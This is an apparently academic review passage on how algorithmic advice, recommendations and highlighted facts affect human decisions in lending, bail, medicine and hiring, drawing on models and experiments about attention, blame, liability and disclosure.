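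Boyacı and colleagues prove that machine advice never reduces accuracy in their model, but it can make some kinds of mistake more common. For example, a loan officer may have 1,000 applicants, of whom only 200 would repay. She is already 80% sure that each one would default, so she refuses them all without investigating. A machine then identifies 600 who would certainly default. Half of the other 400 would repay, so she investigates each of them until she is 80% sure. Her mistakes fall from 200 to 80, but 40 of the 80 are bad loans, and she made no bad loans before. She also works harder with the machine than without it. Boyacı and colleagues find that this happens when attention is very scarce, perhaps because of time pressure or multitasking.

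Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, extend the result on accuracy to every problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs. They measure decision quality by the expected payoff of the final action, before subtracting the cost of checking. Their extension also covers any cost of checking that equals the average reduction in a measure of uncertainty, provided the measure is a continuous, concave function of beliefs. Economists call such costs *uniformly posterior-separable*.

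The proof uses the convex payoff curve from the first section. When the person's belief is in a range where she investigates, investigating moves it to one end of the range or the other, so her average decision quality lies on the straight line between the curve's values at the two ends. Replacing part of a convex curve with such a line leaves the curve convex. Advice spreads her beliefs around the prior, which cannot lower her average decision quality because the curve is convex.

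The call to the employer does not belong to this class of costs, because it costs 0.2 however sure the officer already is, and she cannot make half a call for less. At a score of 0.9, she therefore does not call, even though calling would have made her certain. Recruiters may have faced a similar cost, since opening and reading a section of an application takes about as long whatever they already believe.

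The theory also assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and recruiters who ignored 15% of the recommendations from an AI that was almost never wrong were not doing so. An AI that is right 85% of the time may not be more informative in Blackwell's sense than one that is right 75% of the time, since the two may go wrong on different applicants. But the experiment does not clearly contradict the theorem. On average, recruiters with either AI were right slightly more often than those with none, and the difference in results between the two AIs may be due to chance.

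### Harm with three states

With three states, advice can make decisions worse even under the standard entropy cost. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 are at low risk and gain 1 unit from treatment, 600 have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3, and 100 are severely ill and gain 3. Untreated patients neither gain nor lose. If the doctor could not investigate, she would treat nobody, because treating everyone would cause a net loss of 1,200 units.

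An AI then flags every severely ill patient and nobody else. The table compares her decisions with and without it.

| | Treated without AI | Benefit | Treated with AI | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients (300) | 133 | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients harmed by treatment (600) | 9 | −26 | 0 | 0 |
| Severely ill patients (100) | 86 | 257 | 100 | 300 |
| All patients | 228 | 364 | 100 | 300 |
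| Cost of investigating | | 244 | | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | | 120 | | 300 |

The total benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, even though the AI never makes a mistake and the doctor interprets its advice correctly. Severely ill patients do better, and the doctor no longer harms anyone, but low-risk patients lose all the benefit they had been getting. The doctor saves so much effort that she is better off overall.

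The flag does not help her distinguish low-risk patients from those whom treatment would harm. Among patients without a flag, those whom treatment would harm still outnumber low-risk patients two to one. But the flag removes her main reason for investigating, which was to find the severely ill. The remaining gain of 1 unit per low-risk patient does not justify the effort, so she stops. This cannot happen with two states, because she has only one question to investigate, and any advice that makes her stop must resolve it well enough.

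A sufficiently informative AI would avoid this loss. If it revealed every patient's condition, the total benefit would be 600. If it did this for a random fifth of patients and only flagged severe illness in the others, the benefit would be about 360, slightly less than with no AI. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative, starting from none, in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it.

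Under the entropy cost, advice never leaves the doctor herself worse off after counting her effort. Chen and colleagues find an example, using a different measure of uncertainty, where advice does leave her worse off. This can happen because the effort an investigation takes in these models depends on what she believes when she starts, so advice can change it.

Making advice easier to understand can also lower decision quality. If reading the AI's flag took more effort than learning the same thing directly, the doctor would ignore the flag and go back to investigating, and the benefit to patients would return to 364. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that audits of AI systems record how often people order tests, open records and verify answers, as well as their final decisions.

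The danger is smaller when the task is just to choose the correct label. Under the entropy cost, Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers decision quality if every label is equally important, or if there are only three. They find harm in an example with four labels, where a correct choice is worth 30 for three of the labels and 5 for the fourth, a routine category. Advice that a case is probably routine draws attention away from distinctions among the important categories. The loss is 0.6%, compared with 17.6% in the doctor example.

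### Advice as a trigger for review

The doctor's AI stopped her investigating by accident, but a designer may also choose advice deliberately to start or stop an investigation. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, studies a provider whose algorithm produces a calibrated score and who decides what to tell a human decision-maker about it. She can review the case before making the final decision, but opening a review has a start-up cost. She and the provider share the losses from mistakes.

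The vendor's choice of what to show can lead the officer with the telephone to make too many calls. Suppose each mistake costs 1, of which she pays three-quarters and the software vendor a quarter, and each call costs her 0.15, so she again calls whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2. If the vendor shows her scores of 0.9 and 0.3, she calls about the 500 low scorers and approves the 500 high scorers, 50 of whom default. The vendor would rather show the same message for everyone, because she would then call about all 1,000 applicants and make no mistakes, and the vendor does not pay for calls. But the combined cost of calls and mistakes would rise from 125 to 150.

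Yang finds that the provider designs advice around the beliefs at which the person starts or stops reviewing cases, and does not try to preserve small differences between scores. It may give the same advice for cases she should approve and cases she should refuse, as the vendor does in this example. The person and the algorithm together can then do worse than the better of the two would do alone, even though nobody misreads anything. Making the person liable for more of the losses reduces the problem. If the vendor in the example did not have to pay for any mistakes, it would gain nothing by hiding the scores.

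That remedy assumes that she judges the algorithm correctly. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study a manufacturer that chooses an AI's accuracy and price, and a user who chooses how much effort to put into her own judgement. They find that the user should be fully liable if she has no bias. If she overestimates the AI, she makes too little effort, and shifting some of the liability to the manufacturer can help. Doing so reduces what the manufacturer can gain by exploiting her mistake and may also lead her to make more effort.

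### Withholding, weakening and delaying advice

If constant advice makes people careless, a designer could offer it less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested algorithms that gave advice only when it seemed likely to improve on the person's own first prediction. People who received this selective advice made more accurate predictions than people who received advice every time, and kept more of their own strengths. They also responded more strongly to each piece of advice. The researchers suspect that people get used to constant advice and value it more when it is scarce, but did not test this.

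Two later experiments are less encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did about as well on the uncertain statements with or without advice. The yes-or-no message that helped Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists also made them faster, so it probably did not help by making them try harder.

A designer can also hold the algorithm back until the person has decided. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) studies this in tennis, where an algorithm can overturn an umpire's call. Umpires' initial calls differed when they faced the prospect of review, so an algorithm can change people's decisions without advising them beforehand. The study cannot separate a reaction to the algorithm from a reaction to review of any kind. Because later correction does not always undo the harm of a mistake, this approach is limited to decisions that can wait for the algorithm or be reversed.

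## Recommendations that act as defaults

A judge may be in more trouble for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime if the court's software had recommended detention. The models in the last section leave this out because they assume that a person loses the same amount from a mistake whether or not the algorithm advised against it. McLaughlin and Spiess model advice that changes how much a person loses from a mistake as well as what she believes.

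### The cost of overruling the system

Suppose a judge must release or detain each defendant until trial. Detaining someone who would have behaved costs *c*₁, and releasing someone who then offends or misses court costs *c*₂. She should release a defendant if the risk of misconduct is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal loss of Δ if she releases somebody against the software's advice and it turns out badly. When the software recommends detention, her threshold falls to

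*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

If both mistakes carry a loss of 1 and Δ is 2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Detaining someone against advice may carry no similar penalty, because nobody can see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

The extra loss could come from an audit, a public outcry, or loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh losses relative to a reference point more heavily than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and the judge gives losses λ times the weight of gains, she acts as if Δ were (λ − 1)*c*₂. A judge who expects no audit or outcry but weighs losses three times as heavily as gains would also have a threshold of 0.25.

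Suppose that out of 1,000 defendants, 200 have a risk of 0.1, 600 have a risk of 0.6 and 200 have a risk of 0.9. The software gives the judge only its recommendation, but she also forms an impression at the hearing that is right 80% of the time. The table shows how many mistakes she makes.

| What the software recommends | Mistakes if she does not fear blame | Mistakes if she fears blame |
|---|---|---|
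| Nothing | 200 | 200 |
| "Detain" at 0.6 and 0.9, "release" at 0.1 | 180 | 280 |
| "Detain" at 0.9, "release" at 0.1 and 0.6 | 180 | 180 |
| "Detain" at 0.9, "release" at 0.1, nothing at 0.6 | 160 | 160 |

In the second row, the software recommends what it would do if it decided alone. The 800 defendants it would detain have an average risk of 0.675. A reassuring hearing lowers a defendant's risk to 0.34, and a judge who does not fear blame then releases that defendant. A judge who fears blame detains all 800. She makes the same 280 mistakes the software would make alone, and she would do better without the software.

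McLaughlin and Spiess prove that fear of this kind never improves decisions if the designer and the decision-maker otherwise agree. It might help if they disagree. For example, the reluctant caseworker in Xu's model might investigate more often if she feared dismissing a case she was advised to investigate.

### Silence in uncertain cases

The designer can reduce the damage by giving the intimidating recommendation less often, as in the third row. The software then recommends releasing 600 people whom it would detain if it made the decisions itself. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best recommendation generally differs from the best automated decision, and that under some regularity conditions a small fear of blame shifts the best recommendation in this direction.

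Recommending nothing in the uncertain cases works better still. The judge learns which defendants are in the middle group and can use her own impression of them without extra risk to herself. Compared with the second row, the judge without fear makes 20 fewer mistakes and the fearful judge makes 120 fewer. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if silence carries no penalty, some rule of this kind always does at least as well as the person alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better.

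But a judge who knows the rule can infer that silence means a risk of 0.6. If she expects blame for releasing those defendants too, she will detain them all and make 280 mistakes again. The designer could also stay silent about 150 of the 200 low-risk defendants, which lowers the average risk in the silent group to 0.5. Silence then favours neither action, and she makes 175 mistakes. Scores can also act as implicit recommendations, and the designer of software that shows them can use the same method by withholding those around her threshold.

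### What the person would have done anyway

To use this model, a designer has to know how strongly people fear blame. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) takes an approach that does not depend on why people follow advice. Like the earlier method that treated advice as a medical treatment, it uses *potential outcomes*, the results that would follow from each possible treatment. For a manager considering a job applicant, these are the decisions she would make if the software recommended hiring, recommended rejection or made no recommendation, though only one of these cases actually occurs.

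The manager can make either of two decisions in response to each of three possible messages, which gives eight possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess assume *monotonicity*, meaning that a recommendation may move the manager towards the recommended action but never away from it. This assumption leaves four patterns.

| Manager's response to this applicant | Told "reject" | Told nothing | Told "hire" |
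|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice and rejects | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Ignores advice and hires | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Follows advice, but would reject without it | Reject | Reject | Hire |
| Follows advice, but would hire without it | Reject | Hire | Hire |

A recommendation to hire makes a difference only when the manager follows it and would otherwise have rejected the applicant. To decide whether to recommend hiring, the designer needs to know how good those applicants are. The average quality of all applicants with the same data can be misleading.

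### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this reasoning in an online experiment with 1,083 people. Each participant made hiring decisions on 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad, and could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type, from A to E. A chart showed participants how role and type together determined who was good. All applicants for engineering were good, compared with 60% for sales and 40% for communications. A rational person who knew only the role or only the type would be right 76% of the time.

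The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four algorithms or none, and explained how it worked.

| Algorithm | "Reject" | No recommendation | "Hire" | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | A | – | B, C, D, E | 76.2% |
| Triage | A | B, C | D, E | 78.8% |
| Complementary | A, E | – | B, C, D | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage | A, E | B, C | D | 80.1% |

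The predictive algorithm recommends what would be best if it decided alone, and people who used it did no better than the algorithm alone. People who used any of the other three algorithms did better than both the predictive algorithm alone and people alone.

Type E shows why. Three of the five applicants of this type were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring all five. But two of the good ones were engineers, and participants could tell from their role that they were good. Only one of the other three was good, so "reject" was the more useful advice. Someone who always followed the complementary algorithm would have been right in only 72% of cases. Participants did much better because they often overrode it for engineers.

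Withholding advice helped less consistently. A perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with the complementary triage algorithm, but real participants did no better with it than with the complementary algorithm. Without advice, they seemed to hire people for each role roughly in proportion to how many were good, instead of always choosing the likelier answer. Withholding advice is less useful when the person left to decide is inconsistent. Understanding the algorithm also mattered. Of the 961 participants who had one, 376 answered at least one question about it wrongly, and among them the differences between designs were mostly not significant.

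### Designing from past decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess could design these algorithms because they knew exactly what participants knew. A real employer might have only records of decisions that managers made without advice. From those records, the employer can learn where managers go wrong, but not when they would follow a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore look for a *maximin* design (minimax in terms of losses), which gives the best result in the worst case consistent with the data and a few assumptions. They assume monotonicity, that managers follow at least some recommendations, and that having the algorithm does not make the managers' own decisions worse.

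The remaining assumption is that a manager is at least κ times as likely to follow a recommendation against her own choice when that choice is wrong as when it is right. κ therefore measures how selectively managers follow advice. When both mistakes are equally bad, the software should recommend the opposite of what managers chose only if they were wrong in at least 1/(1 + κ) of those cases. If both "hire" and "reject" pass this test, it recommends the one with the larger guaranteed gain. If neither passes, it makes no recommendation.

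In the experiment, participants without an algorithm hired 67% of type A applicants, and 43% of those hires were bad. If κ is 1, the required share of bad hires is 50%, so the software gives no recommendation for type A. If κ is above about 1.3, it recommends rejection, and the full set of recommendations matches the predictive algorithm. Once κ reaches about 4, the recommendation for type E also changes to "reject", which produces the complementary algorithm. People were right 76% of the time with the predictive algorithm and 82% with the complementary one, but data on unassisted decisions could not have shown which was better. The method also requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers rarely learn.

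An employer could instead try several algorithms at random and choose, for each type of applicant, the recommendation that led to the best decisions. When McLaughlin and Spiess did this with their own data, they got the triage algorithm, although participants had done better with the complementary one. The method assumes that people respond to each recommendation in the same way whatever the rest of the algorithm does. If that were true, this result could only have happened by chance. It is therefore safer to test whole algorithms than to combine the best parts of several.

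### Conviction, blame and habit

A manager may follow a recommendation because she believes it, because she fears the consequences of rejecting it, or because she clicks "accept" out of habit. Her decisions could look the same in all three cases, but how she responds to a change in circumstances should depend on which reason applies.

| Change | If she is convinced | If she fears blame | If it is a habit |
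|---|---|---|---|
| The software recommends an action but adds no new information | No effect | She follows it more | She may follow it |
| Nobody will find out what the software recommended | No effect | She follows it less | No effect |
| She learns that the software has become less accurate | She follows it less | She still follows it if others would blame her for refusing | She still follows it, at least for a while |

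A researcher could also ask the decision-maker for her probability estimate before and after the advice. The estimate should move if the advice convinces her, but it may stay the same if she changes her decision because she fears blame. The researcher could also plant recommendations that she can easily tell are wrong. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, someone who is certain that the advice is wrong has no reason to fear overruling it, because she will not make a mistake. She might still follow it out of habit, or because any disagreement has drawbacks for her even when she is right.

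Participants in the hiring experiment faced no blame for their decisions, and they often overrode the algorithm when they knew better, so much of their compliance probably came from believing the recommendations were right. Judges and doctors have more reason to fear blame than these participants did.

### Evidence from bail courts

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky that added recommendations to an existing algorithm. The state's software already classed defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and officials could give this rating to the judge by telephone. From June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. The calculation of risk did not change. If recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, the new ones should have had no effect on a judge who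 already knew the rating.

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Release without money bail, which started at 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, rose by 15 percentage points more for them than for high-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have come from the information in the risk rating, because the law also required judges to consider it, though Albright estimates that they already did so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

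Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since a judge could point to it if a released defendant committed an offense. This differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a mistake is worse for a decision-maker who overruled advice, whereas in Kentucky a mistake may have been less bad for a judge who followed it. There is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Judges may have taken the law as guidance on how lenient to be, or they may have avoided overriding the recommendation because they had to give a reason, although a few words were enough. Habit is a less likely explanation, because judges' decisions changed as soon as the law took effect.

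Angelova and colleagues found that judges temporarily complied with recommendations more often before elections. This is better evidence that judges comply to avoid blame, since neither the quality of the advice nor a settled habit should change when an election approaches.

### Evidence from malpractice cases

Researchers have tested whether doctors have reason to fear blame for overruling an algorithm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Information about the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient. When both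 had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had been harmed after a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. People thought rejecting an AI's advice was less reasonable than accepting it when the AI had recommended the standard dose, but saw little difference when it had recommended the nonstandard one. However, a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment, which may itself attract blame. The table therefore compares doctors who gave the same dose, using the 1,202 American adults' ratings of the decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7.

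| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreement with the AI added about 0.4 points whether the doctor gave the standard or the nonstandard dose. When 248 German physicians rated the doctor, agreement clearly helped only if the doctor had given the nonstandard dose. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

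These experiments show that doctors have some reason to fear overruling an AI, but not that this fear changes what they do. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, but one psychiatrist also expected to be blamed for trusting it. Evidence from real claims is only starting to appear. A September 2026 opinion article, cited in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, reported that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

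A hospital may be able to make disagreeing with an AI less risky without hiding its advice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment with 282 mock jurors, again about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The extra reading takes time, but it also provides a record of what she thought before she saw the advice. That gives a designer some of the data on unassisted decisions that McLaughlin and Spiess's method needs, provided she reads the scan as carefully as she would without an AI to check it.

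## Choosing which facts to show

The designs so far give the decision-maker a score, a recommendation or nothing. Some systems instead pick a few facts from a long file and leave her to decide what they mean. A hiring tool might point a manager to three lines of an application. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, call this *highlighting*. In their model, the algorithm sees every feature of a case but may reveal at most *k* of them, because the decision-maker has no time for more. She and the designer have the same aims. She can check the highlighted facts and combine them with what she knows, which she can't do with a bare score.

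Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader, both of whom know how common each feature is. A *naive* reader learns from the highlighted facts but ignores why the algorithm chose them. A *sophisticated* reader knows the selection rule and also learns from what the algorithm left out.

### What silence means

Suppose a bank's loan files cover 20 possible warning signs, such as a missed payment or a recent job loss. Each appears in 10% of files, independently of the others. The software shows the loan officer the warning signs that are present, up to five. For one applicant, it shows only a missed payment.

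A sophisticated officer reasons that the software had room to show four more warning signs and didn't, so the other 19 must be absent. A naive officer assumes each of the 19 still has its usual 10% chance of being present, so she expects the applicant to have 2.9 warning signs in total. If she refuses anyone she expects to have more than two, she refuses this applicant, who has only one.

Guo and Spiess measure a reader's error by squaring the difference between her estimate of each feature and its true value, then adding up the squares. In this example, her estimate is the probability she assigns to a warning sign being present, and the true value is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

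| What the software shows | Naive reader's average error | Sophisticated reader's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| The same five items in every file | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Warning signs that are present, up to five | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Choosing facts case by case helps even the naive officer a great deal. Hiding a warning sign adds only 0.01 to her error if the sign is absent, but 0.81 if it is present. Guo and Spiess prove that when yes-or-no features are independent, the best rule for a naive reader is to show the *k* most surprising facts, those furthest from their averages. A fixed list should instead contain the features that are hardest to guess, those present in about half of all files.

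The bank could remove most of the naive officer's remaining error by adding a line saying the file contains no other warning signs. In Guo and Spiess's model, the algorithm can reveal only individual features, so this line is not allowed.

### Designing for the wrong reader

If readers are sophisticated, a designer can use the choice of fact as a code. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to have only a small debt of $1,000, only a large debt of $9,000, both, or neither. The software can reveal only one of the two entries. It reveals the small-debt entry if the applicant has exactly one debt, and the large-debt entry otherwise.

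| Applicant's debts | What the software shows | Sophisticated reader's estimate of the total | Naive reader's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No large debt | $0 | $500 |
| Small only | A small debt | $1,000 | $5,500 |
| Large only | No small debt | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| Both | A large debt | $10,000 | $9,500 |

The sophisticated reader always learns the exact total. The naive reader can be wrong by $4,500, although she would never be wrong by more than $500 if the software always revealed the large-debt entry. Guo and Spiess use an example like this to show that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, since the naive reader's error grows with the size of the large debt. A rule designed for naive readers can also be arbitrarily bad for sophisticated ones. If both possible debts were $9,000, always revealing the same one would suit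 a naive reader as well as any other rule, but would leave a sophisticated reader guessing about the other debt when she could have learned both from a code.

Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best code for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if every feature is a yes or a no and the algorithm may reveal only one. An efficient general method therefore almost certainly doesn't exist. A sophisticated reader interprets a highlighted fact in light of all the other cases in which the algorithm would highlight it, so the designer has to sort all the cases into groups at once.

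A naive reader interprets a fact the same way whatever rule selected it, so the designer can treat each case separately and try every set of up to *k* facts. This is efficient for any fixed *k*, but the number of sets grows quickly with *k*. With 43 features, there are about 13,000 sets if *k* is 3 and 2.7 billion if *k* is 10. For larger limits, Guo and Spiess use a *greedy* method, which repeatedly adds whichever fact reduces the reader's error most. They recommend designing for naive readers because the resulting rules are simpler and sophisticated readers can use them too.

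### How another true fact can mislead

One version of the greedy method stops when no single further fact would help, which can happen too early if features are related. Suppose a third of applicants owe back taxes, another third face a lawsuit, and the rest have neither problem. If a naive officer learns nothing about an applicant with neither problem, she gives each problem a probability of 1/3. If she learns that the applicant owes no back taxes, she correctly rules out that problem but raises the probability of a lawsuit to 1/2, so her total error rises from 2/9 to 1/4.

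The fact is true and she draws the right conclusion from it, but her overall picture of this applicant gets worse. The software can avoid this because its data also show that there is no lawsuit. If it may reveal only one fact, it should name the problem when there is one and otherwise reveal nothing. If it may reveal two, it should show that both problems are absent. The greedy method would never show both, because revealing the first fact alone makes her picture worse.

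### The housing exercise

Guo and Spiess tried several rules on data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area from the American Housing Survey. Each home had 44 characteristics, including its owner's estimate of its market value. The algorithm could reveal any of them except the value. A simulated naive reader then estimated everything she had not seen. Guo and Spiess gave half the weight in the error measure to the value and half to the other characteristics, and scaled the measure so that a reader with no information scored 1.

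| Characteristics shown | Same list for every home | Greedy choice for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With a limit of ten characteristics, choosing them separately for each home cut the error by more than half. The reader also did better with those ten than with all 43. Without a limit, the algorithm stopped once no further characteristic helped. It typically showed 25, and the error fell to 0.13. Showing the most surprising characteristics worked badly, with an error of 0.46 when ten were shown, because many housing characteristics are related.

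The algorithm that beat showing everything knew each home's recorded value and picked the facts that moved the reader's estimates closest to that value. If Guo and Spiess's statistical model of homes were exactly right, no rule without access to the recorded value could beat showing all 43 characteristics. Appraisal software would have to use its own prediction of the value, so its advantage would probably be smaller. The exercise also involved no human readers.

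### Are real readers naive?

Experiments suggest that most people are somewhere between naive and sophisticated. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender saw *N* pieces of evidence about a hidden number and showed a reader at most *K* of them. The sender could not fake evidence but earned more if the reader guessed high. *K* was 1 or 3, and *N* was 10, 50 or the same as *K*.

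Readers knew both numbers, which they needed to judge what they were shown. If a bad product gets a good review 30% of the time, a good review is some evidence that a product is good when it is the only review. But a seller with ten reviews of a bad product to choose from will have at least one good one to show 97% of the time.

Readers trusted the same evidence less when the sender had more to choose from, but their guesses were still too high. Their mistakes were similar in size whether senders withheld evidence or selected it, but selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was far more common. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring senders to show *K* facts does little when *N* is large, since senders already show *K* favorable ones.

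Other experiments found similar failures. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that many readers were not sceptical enough about what a sender withheld unless they got repeated feedback. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders with two attributes to disclose expected that revealing only one would make readers suspicious, but it did not. The senders in Farina and colleagues' experiment had their own aims, so people may read a helpful system's highlights differently. But they still have to make the same kind of inference from what is missing, and many people seem to make it only partly.

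The same distinction applies to summaries written by language models. Guo and Spiess note that a manager may respond to what a summary leaves out, or may fill the gaps with her best guess. Summaries may also contain errors. Guo and Spiess suggest using a language model only to choose which facts to highlight, and showing those facts exactly as they appear in the file. Every fact would then be as accurate as the file, although a designer with different aims could still mislead the reader by leaving facts out.

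A sophisticated reading of a free-form summary may be impossible. Farina and colleagues' readers knew how much evidence the sender had, and Guo and Spiess's sophisticated reader knows the selection rule. Someone who reads a summary instead of the file often knows neither, so she can't tell whether a missing fact was ordinary or the model overlooked it.

### Choosing when to help

A simpler approach is to choose only when to show a piece of information, not which parts of it to show. The method in *Should I stay or should I show?*, described earlier, shows advice only where it is likely to improve decisions. The researchers first tested it on recorded judgements about whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. They would have been right about 81% of the time if they had seen advice only on the roughly 30% of emails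 the method selected.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 545 people in total. Each participant classified 20 emails or 20 blurry images and could get AI help on at most 6 or 14 of them. The learned rule determined when some participants got help, and the others asked for it when they wanted it. Participants classified images correctly 80% of the time with the learned rule and 77% when they chose for themselves. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

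Participants may have gained less on emails because they trusted unrequested advice less. If the AI's answer had replaced theirs whenever the rule showed it, accuracy would have been 85%. On the emails where the rule would show advice, people followed it 85% of the time if it appeared automatically and 96% if they had asked for it. But people probably ask for help when they have no firm view, which would also make them more likely to follow the advice. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

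### Facts that teach

People can also learn what a fact means by seeing it repeatedly. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from tests that an algorithm selects. The algorithm selects them before anyone knows the results, so the choice reveals nothing about the patient, and it does not matter whether the doctor is naive or sophisticated.

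Each test has a true weight in the risk, which the doctor may misjudge. If the tests are independent and on the same scale, leaving a test out adds the square of its true weight to her expected squared error. Including it instead adds the square of her mistake about the weight. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error added if left out | Error added if included |
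|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should select tests 2 and 3, for an error of 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so strongly that she does better without it. In general, a test helps only if the weight she gives it has the right sign and is less than twice the true weight. Noti and colleagues see the same trade-off in weather apps, many of which display humidity instead of the dew point. The dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air feels, but fewer people know how to read it.

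The best set of tests changes if the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm selects all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she never learns about test 1. By the third patient, her total error is lower with all three tests. The more the designer values future patients, and the faster the doctor learns, the more informative the best set of tests becomes.

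Noti and colleagues prove that when tests are independent, it is optimal for the algorithm to select the same set every time, because a test becomes more useful as the doctor gets used to it. But Guan, Raman and Fang show in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) that this policy can be arbitrarily bad when test results are correlated. A doctor who always sees chest X-rays and blood cultures may use them to guess a patient's oxygen level, but she never learns how much oxygen levels matter. The best policy is to vary the tests at first and then settle on one set.

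Even a weak correlation between tests can make it worthwhile to vary which one the algorithm selects. Guan and colleagues consider two equally important tests, of which the algorithm can select one per patient, and a doctor who initially gives no weight to either. If each use of a test halves the squared error in her weight for it, and the designer values each patient 1% less than the one before, alternating between the tests is better once their correlation exceeds about 0.14. Neither team tested its theory on doctors.

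### Revealing which inputs the algorithm used

A designer can also tell people which facts the algorithm took into account, which is called *feature transparency*. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's forecasts. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. This habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

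For example, an algorithm might forecast sales of 100 units when a shop manager expects 140. If her forecast is higher because she knows about a local festival that the algorithm has no data on, she should add the festival's whole effect to the algorithm's forecast. If she has only read the same sales records less accurately, she should use the algorithm's forecast of 100. Splitting the difference and predicting 120 would be a mistake in both cases. To tell them apart, she needs to know what data the algorithm used, but not how it used them.

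In a second experiment, feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. In a third, the error fell by 34% when people were encouraged to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for information that they alone had. A list of inputs might similarly have helped Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, who gave weight to their own impressions of applications even though the AI had already taken those applications into account.

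## What it takes for a human to be meaningfully in the loop

All the designs so far leave at least some decisions to a person, but that person may still have little influence on them. A manager who rejects every applicant the software marks red makes the final decision in name only. An organisation can check five conditions to tell whether a person's involvement is real.

### Five conditions and how to test them

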